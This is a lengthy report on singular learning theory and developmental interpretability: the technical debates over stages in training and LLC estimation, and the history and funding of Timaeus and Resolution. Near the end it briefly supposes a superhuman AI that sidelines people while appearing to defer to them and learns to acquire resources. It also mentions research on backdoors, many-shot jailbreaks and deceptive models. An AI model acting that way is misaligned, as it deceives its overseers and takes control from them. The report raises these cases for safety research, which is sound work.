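For language models of a realistic size, the evidence for stages comes mainly from behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* covers more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers. In all of them, predictions followed the frequencies of short phrases too closely, and the phrases became longer as training went on. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context.

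This matches the start of the three-million-parameter model's training and makes it more likely that the early order is general. It is weaker evidence for boundaries between stages, because a model that shifted smoothly from two-word to three-word phrases would go through the same order. These measurements are also of predictions, so they can't show whether particular circuits formed at the same points in different models.

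### Does degeneracy cause the stages?

In every experiment that tracks the LLC, it changes when behaviour or structure changes. One would expect this even if degeneracy had no influence on learning, because the LLC rises when a network starts to use parameters it did not use before, whatever the cause.

The direction of change is a better test, because the leading terms of the free energy formula imply that a learner should move to solutions with lower loss and a higher LLC. The toy model and the mouse did this at their transitions, but the transformers did not always do so, since their LLC fell in three of the ten stages. The LLC also fell in every run of the mouse experiment after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

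A preference for degenerate solutions could explain these falls, but an ideal Bayesian learner with that preference would have favoured the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theoretical account of these stages is an open problem. When they link the collapse of weights to degeneracy, they also assume that the weights become exactly zero, but in practice the weights only become very small.

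The study's title made a different claim about stagewise development in each version. The workshop version, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, was titled *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. A later title included "Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development". The journal version, which replaced "Drives" with "and", describes the evidence as suggestive and leaves the search for a causal link to future work.

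Establishing a cause would take an intervention. The mouse experiment comes close to one, because changing how fast the reward shrinks changes how much the mouse gains by leaving its first phase. If the reward shrinks by 2% per step, finding the cheese in 10 steps instead of 20 adds 0.15 to the reward, but at 1% per step it adds only 0.09. The free energy formula predicts that a smaller gain will delay the move to a more complex policy, and the mouse did take longer to reach the second phase and sometimes never reached it. But a smaller gain also makes the slope that gradient descent follows less steep, which could delay the move even if degeneracy had no effect.

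Speed of learning is a serious rival explanation for the order of stages in general. Carroll and colleagues mention a model by Nguyen and Reddy in which a network learns to use the examples in its context because doing so is faster than memorising, and later loses the ability when a penalty on the parameters targets the mechanism behind it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how degenerate a solution is without changing how quickly gradient descent can find it.

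## Is singular learning theory a sound basis for the programme?

Critics of the programme generally accept Watanabe's theorems but doubt that they apply to networks trained by gradient descent on limited data. They also doubt that researchers can measure the learning coefficient of such a network well enough to test whether the theorems apply.

### Does SLT explain why networks generalise?

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) starts from the puzzle that Murfet and colleagues had hoped SLT would solve. Large networks generalise well even though they could also have fitted random labels, so training must favour simple functions among the many that fit the data. SLT seems to explain why, since the posterior concentrates where the learning coefficient is low, and the coefficient measures complexity.

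Skalse replied that a low coefficient need not mean a simple function, and gave this model as an example:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. Most people would guess the constant, but a Bayesian learner using this model favours x⁴, even though it looks more complicated, because more of the parameter space lies near it. The constant requires five parameters to multiply to exactly 1, whereas x⁴ requires only that θ₁ equal 1 and the other four products be zero, which can happen in many ways.

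The two functions have the same learning coefficient, though commenters disagreed about which had the lower one. Given enough data to tell the polynomials apart, each of the five terms contributes 1/2, whether or not its target is zero, so every polynomial in the model has a learning coefficient of 5/2. The preference for x⁴ comes from the multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. Skalse's conclusion still stands, and the one-parameter dial that Lau and colleagues devised supports it, because there the learning coefficients do differ.

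Murfet answered that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is, within a given model, to refine a nearly correct parameter setting, not how simple a function is in itself. Murfet then separated two questions that people had been treating as one. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, subject to open questions about infinite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people actually give them. Murfet said existing results were far from answering this. SLT reduces the question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data, which nobody knows. Skalse said that this was exactly the criticism.

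Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that SLT ignores how a model's parameters map to functions. He pointed out that the learning coefficient depends on that map and determines how fast a Bayesian learner's expected error falls. This is correct, but Skalse wanted to know why neural networks have a good map. Foré's point doesn't answer that, because SLT takes the map as given.

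Other commenters argued that simple functions do tend to have low coefficients in neural networks. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so a simpler function leaves more freedom in the parameters. Similarly, if a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four can fit them with one neuron to spare, which adds degeneracy. Skalse agreed that low coefficients probably do go with simple functions in neural networks. But that is an extra assumption about networks, and Skalse thought that anyone who made it could explain generalisation directly from the map from parameters to functions, without SLT.

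They did not settle whether the indirect route through SLT is worthwhile. Murfet considered the link between the coefficient and the error real progress. One of SLT's defenders hoped that a network's symmetries would matter much more than the other details of its map, as they do in parts of physics. Skalse doubted this, because different architectures generalise in noticeably different ways.

The exchange only slightly weakens the case for searching for stages. Murfet conceded that introductory posts had led some people to think SLT had explained generalisation, and said its value lay in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse also expected it to be useful there. The exchange does more to weaken the argument that the programme will help with safety, because developers need to know whether a model has learned the rule they intended. They can't determine this from a low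 coefficient, since the intended rule may not be the one that the network can express most simply.

### Gradient descent as a sampler

Skalse thought experiments showed that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling, and so did not object to treating a trained network as a Bayesian learner. Murfet thought the two probably differed more than Skalse believed.

For free energy to predict the path of a training run, the randomness in training would have to resemble the randomness in a sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual argument. If steps are small, each batch is a tiny part of the dataset, and the gradient noise is much the same everywhere and in every direction, then SGD samples from a Bayesian posterior, with a temperature set by the step size and batch size. Real training violates the condition on noise. As *A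 unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out, a Langevin sampler adds independent Gaussian noise, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the choice of batch and has its own structure. For example, if a network trained with squared error fits every example perfectly, every batch gives a zero gradient and SGD stops moving, while a Langevin sampler would keep moving.

Training would also have to last long enough for the starting point not to matter. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes this as a problem of the order in which two limits are taken. With a little noise and unlimited time, a learner eventually escapes any local minimum and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the noise vanishes first, the learner can stay in a poor minimum forever. Real runs have some noise and limited time, so they lie between these cases. This is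 one reason a Bayesian transition, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon that Chen and colleagues confirmed, may never happen in training.

Developmental interpretability could work with a weaker connection, in which training only tends to drift towards nearby parameter settings that are more degenerate. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, found such a drift mathematically. For example, a model with two parameters and a loss of x⁴y² has zero loss wherever x = 0 or y = 0. Away from the point where these two lines cross, the learning coefficient is 1/2 along the line y = 0 and 1/4 along the line x = 0.

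Suppose the learner starts on the line y = 0. The loss is flat along this line, so plain gradient descent would not move. Noise keeps knocking the learner slightly off the line, and the slope that brings it back also pushes it towards the crossing, where the valley is wider. This push averages about 2/x, where x is the distance from the crossing, so it is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1. Once the learner reaches the crossing, it moves onto the more degenerate line and stays there.

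This could help explain why the LLC fell during three of the transformers' stages. A learner that has to find a simpler solution through random movement would take time to reach it, and its LLC would fall on the way.

The result doesn't yet cover those transformers. It describes movement among settings with exactly the lowest loss, whereas the transformers' loss was still falling. Larsson assumes that noise is equal in every direction and that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out ReLU networks. Larsson also identifies what the limiting motion should be but doesn't prove that the learner's motion converges to it. The theorem keeps the dataset fixed and shrinks the step size, while Watanabe's theorems let the dataset grow. Connecting the two is an open problem. In 2026, Elliott and colleagues still described the relation between SLT and stages in ordinary training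 as conjectural.

### Finite data and imperfect singularities

Skalse also objected to the theory's focus on the limit of infinite data. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a well-behaved learner will generalise given enough data, so a theorem about that limit adds little. The limit can also mislead when the loss has sharp corners. Suppose the loss is the smaller of |x| and |y|, which, like x²y², is zero on two crossing lines. The low-loss region of x²y² bulges at the crossing, but here it consists of two strips of constant width, and a random walk along them spends little of its time near the crossing. Replacing this loss with a smooth approximation creates a bulge. ReLU networks have corners in their loss, so Skalse doubted that the most singular points dominate in practice.

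Murfet replied that whether the limit is a good guide is an empirical question. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with small datasets, as in Chen and colleagues' toy model, but that its usefulness for language models was still an open question.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online essay otherwise sympathetic to the programme, gives reasons to expect trouble in larger models, one of which is that exact degeneracy is fragile. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², the first term dominates at a tolerance of 0.0001, and the valley behaves as if its coefficient were about 1/4. At tolerances far below a millionth, the second term dominates and the coefficient is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary bowl. Watanabe's theorem is about the coefficient of 1/2, but a learner with a few thousand examples would behave as if it were about 1/4. In a real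 network, almost any imperfection in how the model fits the data could add a small term like 0.001w².

The essay's other reason is that large networks have so many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed for the theory to become accurate grows exponentially with their number. For instance, the essay considers splitting a large weight matrix into a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above it. In trained networks, most of these values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th largest. If the first is 1, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth 0.06, with no clear gap between large values and negligible ones. According to the essay, even SLT's predicted growth rate for the free energy is then wrong. The essay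 omits most of the calculation, so this claim is hard to check.

A stronger example is modular addition, the task Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking. A different theory, borrowed from the physics of systems with many parts, predicts the free energy of a Bayesian learner on a version of this task, and experiments agree with the prediction. Each neuron behaves like a random draw from the same distribution and adds a fixed amount to the complexity. SLT's coefficients must be simple fractions, and this amount isn't one, so no single singularity accounts for it.

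The essay still praises several of Timaeus's results, including the work on susceptibilities, but attributes them to "thermodynamics" in a broad sense. Free energy and susceptibility exist for any Bayesian learner, whether or not singularities control its behaviour. On this view, the programme's experiments could succeed even if its explanation of them is wrong.

### How far to trust LLC estimates

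One worry about LLC estimates is that a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at a minimum of the loss. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows what can go wrong on a perfectly straight slope. The sampler slides downhill and finds lower losses than it started with, so the standard estimate is

−(nβ · h · g)²

where g is the steepness and h is the radius within which the sampler stays. With nβ = 1,000, h = 0.01 and g = 0.2, the estimate is −4, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. The number reflects the slope and the chosen radius.

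One way round this is to measure how much the loss varies between samples, which requires no starting loss for comparison. But Cai found that the loss also varies with the batch used to measure it. In five small image classifiers, the measure corrected for this fell partway through training and then rose again, while the uncorrected one kept falling. At the low point, the correction removed about three quarters of the apparent variation. The straight slope also affects this method, which gives +4 where the standard estimate gives −4.

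*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) offers a more hopeful explanation for why estimates at unfinished checkpoints often look sensible. A checkpoint may be at a minimum for the patterns the model has already learned, but not for the full loss. The sampler might then be measuring the geometry of this smaller task. The explanation is still only a proposal, and it develops the suggestion by Hoogland and colleagues that the procedure measures a different landscape.

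Researchers also have to choose how strongly to pull the sampler back to the checkpoint. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the strength where small changes to it leave the estimate unchanged, which is a sensible check. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses strengths of 1 and 5, and *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses 10,000. Different models may need different values, but this spread makes absolute figures from different studies hard to compare. Repeated estimates in the 2026 study typically varied by less than 5%, though repetition can't reveal an error that the settings cause every time.

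Comparisons with exact values are more informative. In deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers with adaptive step sizes ranked networks by complexity more accurately than plain SGLD. But the errors varied in size and direction with how degenerate the setting was. Plain SGLD's underestimates disappeared at less degenerate settings, where the adaptive samplers gave overestimates. If a real network became more degenerate during training, the error could change too and distort the curve. The tests on the largest networks, with about 100 million parameters, covered only settings with the lowest possible coefficient. For other settings, computing the exact value becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 parameters.

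For nonlinear networks, researchers can at least compare samplers. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower method that rejects steps that would distort the distribution. The two methods agreed on a small ReLU network for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

### A test at a billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made the most demanding check so far on a real language model. They studied how Pythia-1B chooses the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They first interfered with parts of the model and watched the output to identify 26 attention heads and other components that do this job. Then they examined the loss landscape around every component at 154 checkpoints.

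With the usual software library's settings, the standard sampler moved typical weights by about three times their own size or more, and none of its runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stay roughly the same. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 test conditions, because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test strings. Keeping the sampler within the region would have required a pull towards the trained weights about 7,000 times as strong. At that strength, the loss hardly influences the sampler, so the result reflects only the pull.

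Ji and colleagues therefore confined their samples to the region directly. Curvature then accounted for nearly all of the estimate, typically leaving well under 0.1%, so the difference between quartic and completely flat directions, which curvature can't detect, hardly mattered at this scale. The estimate also didn't settle on one value. It grew roughly 16-fold over the range they examined, as the samples were made 100 times more sensitive to loss, because the curvatures ran from steep to almost flat without a gap. The essay on thermodynamics had warned of this problem.

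The confined estimates still carried some information. At the final checkpoint, removing a component tended to have a larger effect when its estimate was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Changing the scale used to measure the weights raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. The true LLC doesn't depend on such choices, so the estimates also reflected something else.

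Surprisingly, the sampler that strayed too far was also informative. In a separate set of runs, it damaged the whole model so much that the loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, almost as bad as random guessing. But when it was applied to single components, its readings followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the confined measures did. These readings matched the overall trend but missed the changes from one checkpoint to the next, so they would be of little use for working out when a stage occurred.

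This evidence comes from one model and an artificial task, and more careful tuning might help the standard sampler. It doesn't contradict Urdshals and colleagues' finding that Pythia models with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress. A measure of how sensitive a network is to random disturbance should predict compressibility whether or not it equals the learning coefficient.

By late 2026, researchers had estimated LLCs for language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the same kind of sampling to estimate susceptibilities, rather than LLCs, for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which is a model trained to score other models' outputs. Running the estimator at these sizes is a modest achievement, because there are no exact values to check its results against.

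### Finding stages without SLT

If SLT turned out to be the wrong theory, researchers could still look for stages with other existing tools. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby parameter settings that behave almost like a given checkpoint. It can compare their outputs with the checkpoint's own, so the checkpoint doesn't have to be at a minimum of the training loss, and it needs only a few samples. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tracks how the slopes from different training examples vary together, alongside the LLC, in models of up to 85 million parameters. To save computation, it uses only the first 50,000 parameters of each model, so in the larger models it mostly covers the earliest layers.

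A simpler measure did best in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues scaled each component's output very slightly and recorded how much the predictions changed. Over training, changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Some agreement was inevitable, since removing a component is an extreme form of scaling it down. But this measure is a more direct way to find out when a known component starts to matter than anything based on the learning coefficient.

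Like the LLC, these instruments can flag a change before anyone knows which circuit is forming. But they lack a theory of why learning should happen in stages or what order the stages should follow, so without SLT, developmental interpretability would look more like the work Saphra had been advocating.

The strongest reason to keep the LLC as the main instrument would be that it finds real changes missed by measures that need less compute. The small regression transformer gives some support, because curvature picked out only one of its four stage boundaries. But that curvature measure did not fully account for the nearly flat directions. When the Pythia study accounted for them fully, curvature reproduced the LLC estimate almost exactly. Nobody has applied this fuller measure to the regression transformer to see whether it recovers the other three boundaries.

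## Who pursues the programme, and with what resources?

Most of the research that applies SLT to training has come from a small group at Timaeus and the University of Melbourne. Timaeus had a core team of four and about $142,000 when it started in 2023. By August 2026 it had merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation with a grant of up to $160 million, where SLT is one of several lines of research.

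### The founding of Timaeus

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023, having planned it since June. The core team was the four people who had written the founding post. Murfet was research director. Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company before moving into AI safety. Van Wingerden, who had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach.

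Timaeus's stated mission was to make fundamental breakthroughs in alignment using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences. It expected to add other subjects to SLT and developmental interpretability over time. The organisation is named after the dialogue in which Plato matched the elements with the regular solids. It conceded that Plato was wrong about the elements, but admired his attempt to explain the world with mathematics.

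The team worked remotely and had a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that accepts donations for a project and manages the money, so the project can start work without first becoming a charity.

### Murfet and the University of Melbourne

For its first year or so, Timaeus depended heavily on a university group that it did not run. Murfet still worked as a mathematician at Melbourne, and the collaborators Timaeus listed at its launch included the statistician Susan Wei and five Melbourne doctoral students. Among those students, Edmund Lau was lead author of the LLC estimator paper, Zhongtian Chen of the toy model study and Rohan Hitchcock of the sampler comparison. Timaeus acknowledged in its first progress report that two of the papers it listed were mostly or entirely finished before the launch. Its early budgets leave out the academics' time, so they probably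 understate what the programme cost.

Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile Murfet wrote for MATS, which mentors new AI safety researchers. The move meant giving up a tenured post, and it took developmental interpretability's most senior mathematician from a university to an organisation that relied on grants.

### Where the money came from

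The first grant came through Manifund, which lets selected individuals direct money to projects they think promising. The main backers were Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was also one of Timaeus's two advisers, so the support did not come entirely from outside.

By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It employed the equivalent of 6.5 full-time people and had enough money to last until January 2025. It then asked for another $670,000 in a Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, and received $80,680. The proposed budget set aside $500,000 for staff and $55,000 for computing.

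Larger funders made up the difference. In January 2025 the foundation Good Ventures awarded Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses (Good Ventures, 2025, *Timaeus*), on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In its review of 2024, Timaeus put its funding for 2025 at around $2.5 million, so the grant may have supplied about 60% of it. By then the team had grown to eight, with plans for up to twelve.

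Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking. In its 2025 round, the fund recommended $343,000 for Timaeus. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave Timaeus grants, including one for work by Urdshals and colleagues on compressing language models. Timaeus has not named any AI company as a funder.

### Theory, measurement and application

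Timaeus divides its work into basic science, engineering and alignment. The theorists try to prove how patterns in training data shape the loss landscape, starting with models simple enough to analyse exactly. Researchers also test SLT's predictions on small networks, such as the toy model and the three-million-parameter language model.

The engineers adapt the measurements to larger models. They had feared that a model with more parameters would need many more samples, which would have made the LLC impractical to estimate for large models. But a few hundred samples, from a handful of chains, often gave consistent results even in models with billions of parameters. Consistent results can still be wrong, as Ji and colleagues found with Pythia-1B. Sampling takes more memory than training, but the same methods of splitting a model across processors work for both.

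The applied work began later. Timaeus and AISI started two projects together:

- "Singular psychometrics" was an attempt to tell whether a model that scores well on a test has memorised the answers or can generalise.
- The other project asked how far anyone can compress a model's parameters. This matters for security because a smaller file is easier to steal.

The second project led to the compression paper. Timaeus never published the first, partly because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas.

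Hoogland reported on the other applied projects in August 2026, when closing the appeal that had raised $80,680. Timaeus had proposed four projects and did not try to complete them all. It did not build the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, though someone else built one using a closely related measure. Timaeus also dropped a project on jailbreaks that work by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. A project on deceptive models became the position paper *You Are What You Eat* and fed into later work on choosing training data, while Timaeus folded the planned evaluation into singular psychometrics. Hoogland attributed these changes to a shortage of money and shifting priorities. Donors had given 12% of what Timaeus asked for, so the results are weak evidence about whether the projects were feasible. Still, the applied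 work has produced less than the measurement work.

### Software, teaching and events

The most reusable product is devinterp, a free Python library. It includes code for estimating the LLC, so researchers can try this on their own networks without writing a sampler. Timaeus also shares trained models on Hugging Face, a website for distributing models and data. It was still adding models in July 2026, including versions of Pythia-1B trained by reinforcement learning.

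Much of the teaching material dates from the first summit, in 2023, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online. According to the team's first proposal on Manifund, the organisers recorded over 30 hours of lectures. Between September and November that year, they scheduled a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne, a conference in Oxford and online days for junior researchers to present their work. They also planned to pilot a course in Melbourne in late 2024 on mathematical methods in AI safety. Staff have mentored newcomers through MATS and two similar programmes, Athena and ERA.

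Some of this outreach is for established scientists. When Timaeus launched, its founders thought that AI safety was short of senior researchers and that waiting for young ones to gain experience would take too long. They thought a mathematician or physicist could contribute sooner if given a problem in familiar terms. They recognised that bringing more scientists into the field might also speed up AI capabilities, but expected many of those scientists to become interested anyway.

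By late 2025 these events had institutional partners. Timaeus supported a six-week programme in Sydney with Monash University and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, for mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. It also took part that August in ODYSSEY, a five-day conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley, organised by Iliad. The other partners were PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and Simplex, a research group.

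### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026, staff from Timaeus and from AISI's Alignment Team launched a nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Irving had been chief scientist at AISI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden are on the founding team, but Gietelink Oldenziel is not.

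Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028. Research directors choose their own teams and topics, and report to Irving. In an interview recorded that June, Irving told 80,000 Hours that the six initial areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. SLT is part of learning theory. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. The founders expect SLT to help show when to intervene in training, and oversight research to help decide what behaviour to aim for.

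The new organisation, Resolution, announced its funding in July in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the research needs. Nobody has published how the money will be divided among the six areas. An equal split of the firm part would give learning theory $18 million, about seven times what Timaeus had for 2025. However, the grant may have to last several years, and SLT would share the money with other theories of learning.

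Advertised salaries also reflect the change in scale. In early 2025, Timaeus advertised remote research and engineering jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. In September 2026, Resolution advertised jobs for philosophers in Berkeley at $236,000 to $930,000 (*Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*).

Resolution also intends to spend heavily on AI systems that do research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the team's members, who study the theory of what agents are and how they reason, gave this as one of their reasons for joining. Computing was about 8% of the budget Timaeus proposed in 2024, when it was mostly needed for experiments. SLT may benefit from the shift towards using AI for research, since a computer can check formal proofs and so filter out some of the AI systems' mistakes.

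### Other groups that study training

Researchers including Saphra and Anthropic's interpretability team have studied network development without using SLT. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that Biderman leads, has probably done the most to make this kind of research possible. It trained the Pythia models and released their checkpoints, which both supporters and critics of SLT's measurements have used. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote in 2024 that EleutherAI's interpretability team was pursuing its own version of developmental interpretability. Gleave gave Timaeus some of the credit for popularising the study of training among interpretability researchers.

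Other researchers and organisations share the programme's mathematics or its interest in safety more than its focus on development. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician who was at the University of Amsterdam when Timaeus launched, led the position paper on training data. Simplex studies trained networks using computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics. The Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit that advises companies and government on AI policy, agreed to share the cost of some projects with Timaeus, including one to measure how easily further training undoes a model's safety training.

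AI companies have shown less interest in theory of this kind. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies do hardly any alignment theory, because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work.

### Outside assessments

Gleave's comments on the 2024 appeal are the most informative public assessment by someone close to the funding. Gleave thought Timaeus had quickly built a strong team and produced a substantial amount of research, but Gleave had not studied SLT closely enough to judge whether the approach would work. Gleave was sceptical of elegant theories of deep learning in general, because others had explained little, including the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide networks. Gleave expected Timaeus to notice if SLT turned out to be a dead end and move to something else. Gleave also disclosed two small conflicts of interest: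 advising Timaeus informally and running the shared office where Hoogland worked.

Kosoy considered developmental interpretability one of the most interesting agendas in alignment. Kosoy thought few other agendas tried to understand deep learning directly with a mathematical tool that seemed suited to it.

Academic reviewers have also been favourable. The paper on stages in transformers won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop, and the study of individual attention heads was a spotlight paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether the programme will make AI safer.

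Funders have published much less of their reasoning. Open Philanthropy publicly justified the 2025 award by saying that understanding how data and architecture determine generalisation "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Twelve recommenders evaluated applications on Tallinn's behalf for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round that year (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that there was no time to seriously investigate every promising application, so a grant from the fund is weak evidence that anyone examined the mathematics.

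The 2026 grant is larger but is even weaker evidence of support for SLT in particular, because Coefficient Giving was backing a group of experienced researchers with six areas of work. Resolution had also said at its launch that all of its bets could fail. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*). Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation.

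## How did the programme's goals change from 2023 to 2026?

The programme started by looking for stages in training. By 2026 its researchers were trying to choose training data that would make a network develop a particular structure. Developmental interpretability, which had been the whole agenda, became one application of SLT, and SLT became one of several lines of research at Resolution.

### From one agenda to several

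When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it was working on SLT and developmental interpretability, and expected to broaden its agenda over time. It did so in its February 2024 update, which described developmental interpretability as "always a first step, not the end goal". Timaeus thought it had validated the basic premises of its original agenda, and was impatient to connect them with the central problems of alignment. The update also replaced the term "phase transitions" with "developmental stages".

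The update added two lines of research. "Structural generalisation" would study which internal structures are involved when a change in a model's inputs changes its predictions. Timaeus hoped this would lead to tools that detect when a model is working unusually. "Geometry of program synthesis" would study which kinds of solution a network tends to learn, and might help explain why some systems pursue goals or seek power. Developmental interpretability was still to get most of the effort in 2024, but the aim was now to find and analyse circuits automatically, and to apply its tools to GPT-2 by the end of the year.

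In November 2024, a short AXRP interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), included a discussion of "SLT that isn't developmental interpretability". Timaeus also separated the two in its review of 2024. Researchers can study a network's development without SLT, as Saphra does, or use SLT to interpret a network without studying its development. In the review, Timaeus still called the developmental perspective central but no longer used the names of the two directions added a year earlier, although theoretical work on how networks represent programs continued.

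The work was now unified by a proposed link between four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path that training takes, and the algorithms in the finished network. Timaeus called this the S4 correspondence. Stages in training, the main focus of the 2023 agenda, were now one of the four. The review also divided the work into "reading" a network's internal structure and "writing" it through the choice of data.

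### Why training data moved to the centre

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out the new safety case in *You Are What You Eat* in February 2025. They began with how developers already align models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the preferred ones. In Constitutional AI, written principles help produce the training signal. Safety fine-tuning continues training on examples of good behaviour. All three methods change the data the model effectively learns from, without directly editing its algorithms.

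Whether such methods work therefore depends on a chain of causes. The data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training towards certain internal structures, and those structures determine what the model does in situations that training didn't cover. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued that developers who don't understand this chain can observe good behaviour in tests but have little basis for expecting it elsewhere. They concluded that aligning models through training data requires a theory of each link.

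The main danger in the 2023 safety case was a sudden change that nobody saw coming, but in the 2025 argument, a model that gradually learned the wrong rule would be just as dangerous.

### From data to the loss landscape

The loss landscape depends on the data partly by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. In the model y = a·b·x, for example, the values of a and b that fit the data perfectly form a smooth curve when the slope in the data is 6, but two crossing lines when it is 0, even with the same architecture.

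It is much harder to say which pattern in a large dataset produces which feature of the landscape. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggested that "deeper" patterns, which explain more of the data, produce deeper structures. This is consistent with how deep linear networks and small language models learn, since both start with the strongest or simplest patterns.

Some deep patterns may be dangerous. Acquiring resources helps with many different goals, so a model trained on a wide range of tasks might learn to do it in general. A superhuman system that has learned that people make comparatively poor decisions might sideline them while appearing to defer to them. Murfet has called this possibility the "Queen's dilemma".

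One objection to this link is that it leaves out the model's influence on its own data. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine what it experiences. A simulated mouse that always heads for one corner rarely finds out what happens elsewhere, so the data it learns from depend on what it has already learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledged that any adequate theory would have to account for this influence. The architecture also matters, so a rule about which data produce which structure might hold for one kind of network but not another.

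### From the landscape to internal structure

The argument for the next link is based on the free energy formula and includes the paper's most specific warning. Even if the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the training data, training may produce a simpler behaviour that fits slightly less well.

For example, suppose the intended rule has an average loss 0.001 lower than a shortcut's, but a learning coefficient higher by 50. Ignoring constant terms, a Bayesian learner favours the shortcut until it has seen about 670,000 examples. More data would eventually solve the problem, but developers wouldn't know how much they needed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues added that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot, which sacrifices some accuracy for lower complexity, could make the problem worse.

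To apply this account of Bayesian learners to ordinary training, the paper assumes that more steps of gradient descent change which solutions are favoured in a similar way to giving a Bayesian learner more examples. Its main evidence is the regression study by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached the general solution before moving to the memorised one. That result fits the assumption, but it comes from one artificial task, and training in Chen and colleagues' toy model did not always follow the posterior.

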